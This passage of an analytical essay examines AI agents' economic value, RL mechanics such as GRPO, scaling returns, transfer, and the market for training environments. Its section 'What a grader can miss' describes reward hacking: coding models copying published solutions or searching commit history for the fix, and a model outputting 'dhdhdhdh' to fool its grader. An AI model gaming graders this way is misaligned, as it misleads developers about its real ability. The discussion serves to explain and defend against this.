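H is how long the task takes without AI, R is how long it takes to check the model's work, and w is the probability that the work is good enough. The model saves time if w is greater than R/H. GDPval graders took over an hour per comparison, so one hour is a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, value for R.

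| Benchmark and model | Time without AI | Success rate | Expected time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Opus 4.1 | 7 hours | 47.6% | 4.7 hours | 33% |
| GDPval, GPT-5.5 | 7 hours | 84.9% | 2.1 hours | 71% |
| Remote Labor Index, Manus | 28.9 hours | 2.5% | 29.2 hours | none |
| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 | 28.9 hours | 41.3% | 18.0 hours | 38% |

By this estimate, trying an agent on a typical Remote Labor Index project wasted time in 2025 but is worthwhile now. Patwardhan and colleagues also found potential savings when they analyzed this approach on GDPval. The formula assumes that the worker catches every bad result. If a mistake gets through, fixing it later may cost more than the AI saved. But a worker who can repair a flawed draft need not start from scratch.

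The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $360. These figures are upper limits on the cost of the attempts, because many used less than the full budget, but they leave out the cost of checking the results.

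### Revenue compared with wages

Patel's argument from revenue depends on how much less AI companies earn than people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, roughly 10,000 times AI companies' revenue, and he attributes the gap to abilities that AI lacks.

His figure for wages is reasonable. If the world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, half of that goes to workers, and office workers get 40 percent of that half, then office workers earn $20 trillion. As a rough check, workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion in the United States, which has about a quarter of the world economy, so workers in the same occupations might earn about $12 trillion worldwide. Other office jobs would add to that.

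His estimate of four orders of magnitude for the gap was too large. One ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, but Altman had said in November 2025 that OpenAI alone would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. That is an executive's unaudited projection, but it implies a gap of about three orders of magnitude.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes revenue growth at the leading AI companies in 2025 as historically fast. But even if OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $200 billion a year, that would be only 1 percent of $20 trillion. Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all office work.

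Because AI is cheap, its share of the work could be much larger than its share of the spending. If AI companies charged a tenth of what people used to earn for the same work, $200 billion in revenue would represent $2 trillion of work, or 10 percent of the total. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by also reporting "dollars earned", which values each completed project at the freelancer's price.

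Users also get value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates that this consumer surplus was worth $172 billion a year to Americans by early 2026. That is less than 6 percent of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn, and much of it may have nothing to do with paid work.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

People who reject Patel's conclusion say, as Nadella does, that businesses take a long time to change. Patwardhan and colleagues give electricity, airplanes and computers as examples of this slow change. They built GDPval partly to measure what AI can do before its effects appear in economic statistics.

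Stanford HAI reports that about 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI within three years, faster than people took up the personal computer or the internet. But this measure includes people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. A hospital or bank that uses an AI agent has to decide who may give it access to records, who checks the agent's work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

Programming is some of the best evidence for Patel, who says that AI provides little value outside it. Karpathy's sudden switch to agents in late 2025 shows that people can change how they work very quickly when a tool is good enough. But programming is an unusually easy case because it has automatic tests and written records.

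Freelance markets are another useful comparison because a client can replace an illustrator with AI without reorganizing a company. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied more than 2.2 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by only about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

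This small drop in a market with few obstacles to switching suggests that, at least until March, clients kept hiring freelancers in large part because AI couldn't do the work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent then and has since risen roughly tenfold. If ability was the main obstacle, clients should now be replacing freelancers much faster on this kind of project. If they aren't, the more likely reasons are habit, distrust or the trouble of checking the work.

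Total spending on freelancers would be a poor measure of how much paid work AI can do, because AI can create work as well as replace it. In November OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Researchers would instead need to follow the same kinds of project over time.

Layoffs do not yet show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, less than 0.1 percent of US employment. The count leaves out jobs lost when companies quietly stop hiring, and it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

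Patel's comparison with a skilled immigrant, which he takes from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests a more direct test. An employer could give an agent a vacant remote job with the same manager, documents, software and permissions as a new employee, without redesigning the job around it. If the agent did as well as a human recruit after six months and similar employers still refused to use it, slow adoption would be the better explanation. If it could not do the job despite having everything a recruit gets, it would lack an ability the job requires.

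The comparison is imperfect because many skilled immigrants cannot start work at once. A foreign doctor may wait years for a license, and an AI could face similar legal barriers however capable it was. The test would therefore work best in jobs that need no license and where mistakes do little harm.

The two explanations are closely connected. A company can hire an immigrant without reorganizing because the immigrant can do the whole job, but if an AI does 80 percent of the job, the company has to reorganize so that someone does the rest. Electric motors likewise did not replace factory workers one for one, and owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. Slow adoption can therefore result from missing ability, and the AI may still prove very profitable once companies have rearranged the work.

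## How reinforcement learning works and how far its gains reach

When a model lacks an ability that a job requires, AI companies usually try to add it through more reinforcement learning. Their success depends on how much the model learns from its attempts and whether that learning carries over to work it never practiced.

### One update, step by step

The best-known method for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Take the pivot table again, with a grader that gives 1 point for a correct table and 0 for anything else. One update goes like this:

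1. The model attempts the task a number of times, say eight.
2. The grader scores every attempt. Suppose that two succeed and six fail.
3. The training program calculates the advantage of each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the weights. Every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in that context, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

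Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r is an attempt's score, and the standard deviation (std) measures how spread out the group's scores are. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the two successes together carry as much weight as the six failures.

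Suppose that the two good attempts added up the sales and the six bad ones counted them. The model was choosing "sum" about 25 percent of the time, and one small update might raise that to 27 percent. Training repeats this over many tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 8,192 attempts, in each of 200 training steps. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, because the old model's attempts become a poor guide once the new model behaves differently.

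If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the weights stay the same. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they left such tasks out of each update, and also when they permanently dropped any task that the model had solved in at least 90 percent of its attempts.

Large groups help with hard tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is:

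$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 2 percent, roughly the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, the chance of at least one success is 15 percent in a group of eight attempts and 73 percent in a group of 64. One success among 64 has an advantage of about +7.9, so it gets a large weight in the update.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a score is at most:

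$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Chance that 64 attempts are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 6% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 73% |
| 25% | 0.81 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1 | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 0.14 | 73% |

At a 2 percent pass rate, nearly every attempt fails, as expected, so its score yields only 0.14 bits of information on average. The limit on information per attempt doesn't depend on the attempt's length. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers tasks that take a model a million tokens. Even at the ideal pass rate of 50 percent, the model gets at most one bit from each attempt, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every token. Ord concludes that RL on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing.

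In his October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called RL "terrible", though better than what came before it, and compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. If a model takes several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, the update makes all its steps more likely, including the wrong turns. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

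Over many attempts, a wrong turn that lowers the chance of success will appear more often in failures than in successes, so the updates will discourage it on balance. But averaging out the effects of chance takes a lot of attempts, so Karpathy is right that the method is wasteful.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and can produce strong gains in as few as ten. The argument from bits does not explain this. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining is unrelated to the task, while every bit from RL is about whether the task succeeded. It adds that models improve less when they imitate their own successful attempts than with RL, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

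A few bits can also be enough to select among strategies a model already has. Twenty bits can pick one strategy out of a million, and ten steps of the size Cheng and colleagues used could supply up to about 80,000 bits. That is plenty when the model has a suitable strategy and seldom uses it, but far too little for learning English from scratch, which is why RL depends so heavily on the earlier stages of training.

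Designers can also get more information out of each attempt. If a grader counts how many of ten checks a pivot table passes, the score has 11 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. Partial credit also lets the model learn from tasks it cannot yet do, because attempts in a group can score differently even when none fully succeeds. But the model may collect points on the easy checks and neglect the one the customer cares about.

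Grading each step of an attempt addresses Karpathy's complaint more directly, because the grades show where the attempt went wrong. But *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that models that grade intermediate reasoning require extra compute, while scoring only the outcome takes little compute but gives a weak signal. Karpathy also warned that language models are easy to fool as graders. He described a model that learned to write nonsense like "dhdhdhdh" because its grader gave the nonsense full marks.

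### Returns to computing power

The best-known estimate of what more RL can achieve is very pessimistic. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concluded that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more computing power for RL. He reasoned as follows:

1. OpenAI published two charts of how its o1 model scored on AIME, a mathematics contest. With 100 times more RL, the score rose from about 33 to 66 percent. With 100 times more computing power for answering the questions, it rose from about 20 to 80 percent.
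2. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, or 10,000 times more computing power to go from 20 to 80 percent. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Each new GPT generation used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining. Two outside estimates suggest that matching such a gain by thinking longer takes about 1,000 times more computing power per answer.
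4. Doubling the number of tenfold increases means squaring that figure, and 1,000² is a million.

According to Ord, companies had still been able to scale up RL at little extra cost because they started with so little of it. If RL uses 1 percent as much computing power as pretraining, increasing RL tenfold raises the total cost of training by only about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected the other companies to manage perhaps one more tenfold increase at little extra cost.

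Ord's data are thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so he had to infer that each covered a 100-fold range. His RL training curves all come from one mathematics contest, AIME. Comparisons of o3 with GPT-5 on two other benchmarks fit the same pattern only if GPT-5 had about ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord had to assume. One of the two outside estimates in the third step comes from programs that play a two-player board game. Squaring also magnifies any error. If thinking 100 times longer were worth a GPT generation, the answer would be 10,000 instead of a million. If a better training method made RL improve scores as steeply as longer thinking does, the answer would be 1,000. The calculation is good evidence that RL brought slowly diminishing returns on AIME in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't establish the million as a constant.

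*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites Ord's figure and accuses optimists of borrowing the prestige of pretraining, whose returns were highly predictable, for a method with no well-fitted public trend. Khatri and colleagues had published such a trend two months earlier, though for smaller models than the leading companies sell. They spent more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and found that performance on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

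$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with an amount of computing C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. A run has made half its possible gain when C reaches C<sub>mid</sub>, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the paper's best method, which means a run has made 90 percent of its possible gain at three times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99 percent at ten times. Training beyond that point can add at most the last 1 percent.

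When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, it predicted the second half closely. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A larger model beat the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the RL computing. Reaching a ceiling may therefore mean only that the method or the model needs to change.

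Experiments by Shen, Li and colleagues make a single exchange rate like Ord's look even less plausible. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), they trained small language models on records of chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with better pretraining did better after the same amount of RL, and each tenfold increase in RL helped more if the model had seen more pretraining data. As the total budget for their smallest model grew, the best share to spend on RL rose from 5 to 32 percent. They found the same link between pretraining and RL in mathematics, using a model with a billion parameters. If this holds for much larger models, a company that improves its pretraining will also gain more from the same amount of RL.

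To test how far one can extrapolate, Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to 200 steps of training and compared their forecasts with results up to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing. The forecasts held up well in mathematics and less well in coding and planning. Performance kept rising along a straight line in a run on mathematics alone, but started to level off in a run that mixed mathematics and code. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, successfully predicted results in two video games at up to 100 times more computing. But in one game the best model size did not grow steadily over one stretch, and they argue against expecting such laws in every environment. So a company cannot assume that performance in a new simulated workplace will be as predictable as it is in mathematics.

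The companies report steady returns from RL. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes scores that rise by an equal amount each time the number of RL steps is multiplied by a fixed factor, with smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. These reports contradict the idea that RL has stopped working, but they are consistent with Ord's arithmetic, because each equal gain can still require ten times more computing. The leading companies publish too little for outsiders to repeat his calculation for current models.

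### New solutions, or better odds on old ones

RL might teach a model solutions it could not have found before, or it might only make the model more likely to choose good solutions it already had. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If RL adds new solutions, the trained model should still beat the original when each gets a thousand attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many attempts.

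An invented example with two tasks shows how this can happen:

| | Task A, one attempt | Task B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | nearly 100% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training makes the model far more dependable at task A, but it loses the rare approach that sometimes solved task B.

Other researchers dispute how general this result is. Liu and colleagues reported, also in 2025, that much longer RL training let a small model solve problems it could not solve before. Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given many attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and that checking the reasoning can change which model scores higher.

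Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model seldom solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13 percent of the model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's answers to that question.

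That 13 percent may not reflect discovery, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the original model uses 2 percent of the time has about a 72 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In chess, Shen and colleagues could look more closely by calculating the model's probability for every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

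The evidence favors Yue and colleagues on the usual effect of RL, though not on what RL can do at its best. Their finding also matters less for long tasks than it first seems to. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success at each step to 99 percent, it will complete the task 82 percent of the time without having learned any new step. A user would reasonably call that a new ability. RL cannot produce this gain when one of the steps requires something the model never does, because it cannot reward an action that never occurs.

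### Transfer to untrained work

Nobody can build a training task for everything an office worker does, so the value of RL depends on how well training on some tasks transfers to others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task, one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but not at everything else.

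They argue that this happens because RL makes a model more likely to reuse strategies that worked on the training problems, including on other problems that look similar. This helps when the new problem calls for the same strategy and hurts when it needs one that training has suppressed. By the same logic, a model that has practiced hundreds of spreadsheet tasks whose answer was a total may wrongly give a total to a customer who wants an average.

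Amodei thinks RL will generalize better as models train on a broader range of tasks. He recalled that GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalize well to other text, while GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet, did. He thinks RL is following the same path as it expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds environments to give the model enough variety to generalize, rather than to teach it each skill. He also said that training on tasks with checkable results already substantially improves performance on tasks without them.

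The comparison with GPT-2 is reasonable, but it depends on having varied training tasks. The internet already contained text on nearly every subject, whereas someone has to build each RL task and its grader. Amodei gave Patel no measurements of transfer, and he runs a company that sells the models. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with that. It is far ahead of earlier models in mathematics but did slightly worse than its predecessor on an adapted version of GDPval.

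However, uneven progress does not prove that transfer is weak. In an April comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy gave two reasons for the dramatic progress in programming: its results are easy to verify, while those of writing are not, and it is so valuable to business customers that the companies put most of their effort into it. Writing might have improved much more if they had worked on it as hard.

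Experiments on mathematics, code and chess cannot establish how much training on some office tasks improves a model's performance on others. A better test would be to train a model in simulated versions of several office programs and measure how much its score improves in one left out of training. A large improvement would support Amodei's view, while a small one would mean that companies have to keep building tasks for each new kind of work, as Patel suspects.

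### What a grader can miss

Reward hacking is possible because a grader measures only something that usually goes along with good work. Barber and Denain heard of coding models that looked up a published solution or searched a project's history for the later change that fixed the bug. Such an attempt receives the same score as an honest solution, and therefore the same advantage in GRPO, so training will favor cheating if it is easier than doing the task.

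Hard tasks need especially accurate graders. Suppose that a grader accepts every good attempt and wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones. Among the attempts it rewards, the share that are bad is:

$$\text{bad share} = \frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If the model solves the task half the time and the grader wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad attempts, only about 2 percent of the rewards go to bad work. If the model solves the task only 2 percent of the time, about half of the rewards from the same grader go to bad work. To get that share below 5 percent on the harder task, the grader would have to accept no more than about one in a thousand bad attempts.

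Random mistakes mostly add noise, which more attempts can average out. A loophole is worse because the model can use it again, and every reward makes it more likely to do so. More computing power does not solve this problem and can make it worse, since a longer run gives the model more chances to find a loophole. The training score will keep rising as the model exploits the loophole, so a company that watches only that score may mistake hacking for progress.

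Designers respond by testing a grader, reading the attempts that score well, and closing the loopholes they find. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". They also report that models had become better at not exploiting graders over the previous year. A company can also keep some checks out of training and use them to see whether the model's work has improved along with its score.

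All these remedies assume that somebody can recognize good work. Amodei said that his one fundamental doubt, even over a long period, was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that training on checkable tasks would carry over to such work, but said it might do so only partly.

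## What spending on reinforcement learning assumes about AGI

Someone has to write every training task, build the software around it and make a grader that models cannot easily fool. AI companies disclose little of what they pay for this work, but reporters and analysts have found enough prices to show how large the spending is.

### What AI companies pay for training tasks

The people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex programming task could cost $20,000, but that was rare. The simulated software can cost extra. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026; Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host) give a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and report that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good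 copy of a complicated product such as Slack.

Training a model on a task usually costs more than the task itself. Mechanize, a startup that builds programming environments, estimates that a model uses about $2,400 of computing power per task during reinforcement learning. The estimate suits Mechanize's business because it implies that a company that saves money by using badly made tasks will waste more on computing than it saved.

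The best-known budget figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate Anthropic would need another $2.4 billion of computing power to train on them. Barber and Denain compare the plan with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A billion dollars is less than 3 percent of Anthropic's own expenses in the first nine months of 2026, which MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts at $34.5 billion, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure.

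The market for expert data has grown fast, as shown by the accounts of Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists to write tasks and scoring criteria. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put the company's revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from AI model developers. Mercor pays the specialists roughly two thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same report.

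Newer figures for Mercor are higher but less reliable. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, posted in July that annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor calls this "annual recurring revenue" (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*), but model developers can end a project when their needs change (周, 2026, *揭秘Mercor*). Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that the annualized figure reached $3 billion by the end of October.

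Recruiters now advertise specialist rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. If two thirds of the price of a $1,000 task goes to the specialist, that share buys about an hour and 40 minutes of an attorney's time at those rates, or five and a half hours of an engineer's.

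### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel says he is confused by people who expect AGI soon and also welcome this kind of training. His argument runs as follows:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they will not.
2. If they will, training them in advance to use office software is pointless.
3. If they will not, AGI is not near.
4. Therefore, either the training is pointless or AGI is not near.

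He points out that people do not rehearse every program they might ever need before they start work. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice and do useful work with them, so the hardware is already good enough. If an AI could learn like a person, robotics would largely be solved. Instead, companies have to go into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

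Patel's conclusion is a problem only for someone who thinks both that AGI is near and that the training is worth its price.

The first premise is logically true, as long as "soon" and "learn on the job" keep the same meaning. But it leaves out the intermediate case Patel expects, in which models learn on the job a little at first, then somewhat better, over five to ten years. A model that learns some things on the job would still need training in advance, though less of it.

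The third premise holds if AGI must learn as people do, which is how Patel uses the term. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system that had practiced most kinds of paid work before deployment could count as AGI even if it learned nothing afterward. Such a system would not qualify if, as Patel argues, jobs involve small tasks that nobody can foresee, but that is an additional claim about jobs.

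The second premise is the weakest. A skill can earn back its cost long before something better replaces it, and people buy many things they expect to be obsolete in three years.

### Whether purchased expertise counts as progress

Patel cites Beren Millidge in support of his argument. Millidge says that when a new model does better on benchmarks, people should think of the "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" as well as computing power and clever research. These experts write questions, answers and examples of reasoning for exactly the abilities that improve.

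Millidge compares this to expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program whose builders asked specialists how they made decisions and wrote the answers down as rules. Today, specialists supply examples and the model learns from them. He takes the need for so much expert help as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning. He also thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow.

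The first part of this argument is a good warning about trends. If a model's accounting score rises by 20 points after its developer buys thousands of accounting tasks, the rise shows that the purchase worked, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do in a field for which nobody has bought tasks. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of an improvement came from such purchases, because companies do not publish their training data. The mathematics of 2026 is a partial exception. Experts could write practice problems for the models, but they had no solution to the Navier–Stokes problem to give them.

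Millidge's claim about cost is easier to check, at least roughly. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. The United States has more than 800 distinct occupations, according to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Giving every occupation as many tasks as DeepSeek used for coding, at $1,000 per task plus $2,400 of computing power, would cost:

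$$800 \times 24{,}667 \times \$3{,}400 \approx \$67 \text{ billion}$$

That is a little over 2 percent of the $3 trillion a year that Americans earn in the 44 occupations GDPval covers. Ten times as many tasks would still cost less than a quarter of those annual wages, and the company would pay for the tasks only once.

Spending $67 billion would not necessarily automate the economy. Training on DeepSeek's tasks did not automate programming, many of the 800 occupations involve physical work, and few have anything like the automatic tests that make code easy to grade. But expense alone is not a strong reason to think the approach must fail.

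Quality may be a bigger obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. One worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the job. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026), a report on the Chinese market, describes an extreme case. A Beijing developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. Several layers of subcontractors took a share, and the students who did the work were paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Because buyers usually inspected only 3 to 5 percent of an order, suppliers did the first 5 percent carefully and filled in the rest with automated scripts. Some large buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not.

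An optimist can agree with Millidge about where the progress comes from and still expect much more of it. A company finds a valuable skill that its model lacks, buys tasks for it, trains the next model and uses the revenue to start on another skill. Foody says that RL can now teach a model almost any task that people can clearly define and score, so the bottleneck is environments to practice in. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that he had just bought a company that builds them. If he is even partly right, this process could automate much of paid work without ever producing a model that learns as a person does. It would go faster still if AI wrote many of the tasks.

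### Why a company that expects AGI might still buy office skills

Patel's second premise doesn't account for how little it costs to copy a model. If every copy had to learn Excel for itself, a million customers would each pay for the same learning. It would be better to teach one copy and distribute the result, even if the others could have learned alone. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company or situation.

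"Pointless" is too strong, because what a model learns can be copied cheaply, but that does not justify the present method at its present price. A model that learned as people do could practice in an ordinary copy of Excel, and its developer could distribute what it had learned. Nobody would have to pay accountants to write a thousand graded tasks. Someone who expects such a model next spring therefore has a good reason to postpone ordering those tasks.

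Other people who expect AGI soon defend RL as a step toward automated AI researchers. Patel replies that an automated researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so companies that teach this skill must expect to need built-in office skills for some time. This is a fair objection to defending the whole budget as preparation for automated research. But it does not apply to a large part of the budget, because AI researchers write code, and coding environments are in highest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel. Teaching office work also does not have to delay research much. Even 100,000 office tasks would cost about $340 million, including computing power, which is under 2 percent of OpenAI's projected computing budget for research and development.

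A more ambitious defense is that training on enough different tasks may produce a general learner, in which case slides are useful because they are so unlike code. It is uncertain how far RL transfers, but companies' purchases provide a clue. Kourabi and Patel say that AI laboratories want breadth as well as volume, and that spending on photography, music and design has picked up. One would expect this if the laboratories hoped for general learning. But suppliers also make copies of food-delivery sites like DoorDash and Uber Eats, and a second such site adds little variety. It is more useful to a company that wants its agent to be dependable on that site and doubts that practice on the first will be enough.

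An AI company could tell from its own records whether broad training is producing a general learner. If it is, each new program should take fewer tasks to master than the one before. When that number gets close to zero, the company can stop buying tasks for new programs, and it will have something much like the learner Patel describes.

The most practical defense is that office skills bring in revenue, which pays for research. This argument works even for someone who expects AGI in 2028, because the company has to pay its bills until then. Anthropic's accounts mostly support the argument, since customers are already paying for most of the research. According to MarketWatch, the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as its $34.5 billion of expenses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had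 an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion that quarter. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

Post-training can evidently produce models that people will pay for. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came from RL and other post-training. But Anthropic's totals do not show how much customers pay for office work, and many may be paying for code.

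Revenue also has to grow much faster to pay for chips than to pay for training tasks. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If demand stopped growing, Anthropic could cut its orders for office tasks within months, but it would still owe the money for computing.

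### When the training pays for itself

Training on a skill pays for itself when the profit from customers covers the price of the tasks and of the computing power used to practice them:

$$N \times v \times Y \geq n \, (p + c)$$

On the left, N is the number of customers, v is the extra profit per customer per year, and Y is the number of years before the skill loses its value. On the right, n is the number of tasks, p is the price of a task, and c is the cost of computing power per task.

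A thousand tasks at $1,000 each, plus $2,400 of computing power per task, cost $3.4 million. If better spreadsheet skills brought in a hypothetical $600 of profit a year from each customer, or $50 a month, after paying to run the model, about 5,700 customers would repay the training in a year, and Excel has vastly more users than that.

Suppose a biology laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and an AI that could read them would be worth $20,000 a year to it. If the laboratory paid that full amount, the same training would take 170 years to pay for itself.

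| Skill | Who benefits | Profit per year | Time to repay $3.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot tables | 1 million customers at $600 each | $600 million | 2 days |
| Pivot tables | 5,700 customers at $600 each | $3.4 million | 1 year |
| One insurer's rules for claims | 10,000 employees at $600 each | $6 million | 7 months |
| One laboratory's slides | 1 laboratory | $20,000 | 170 years |

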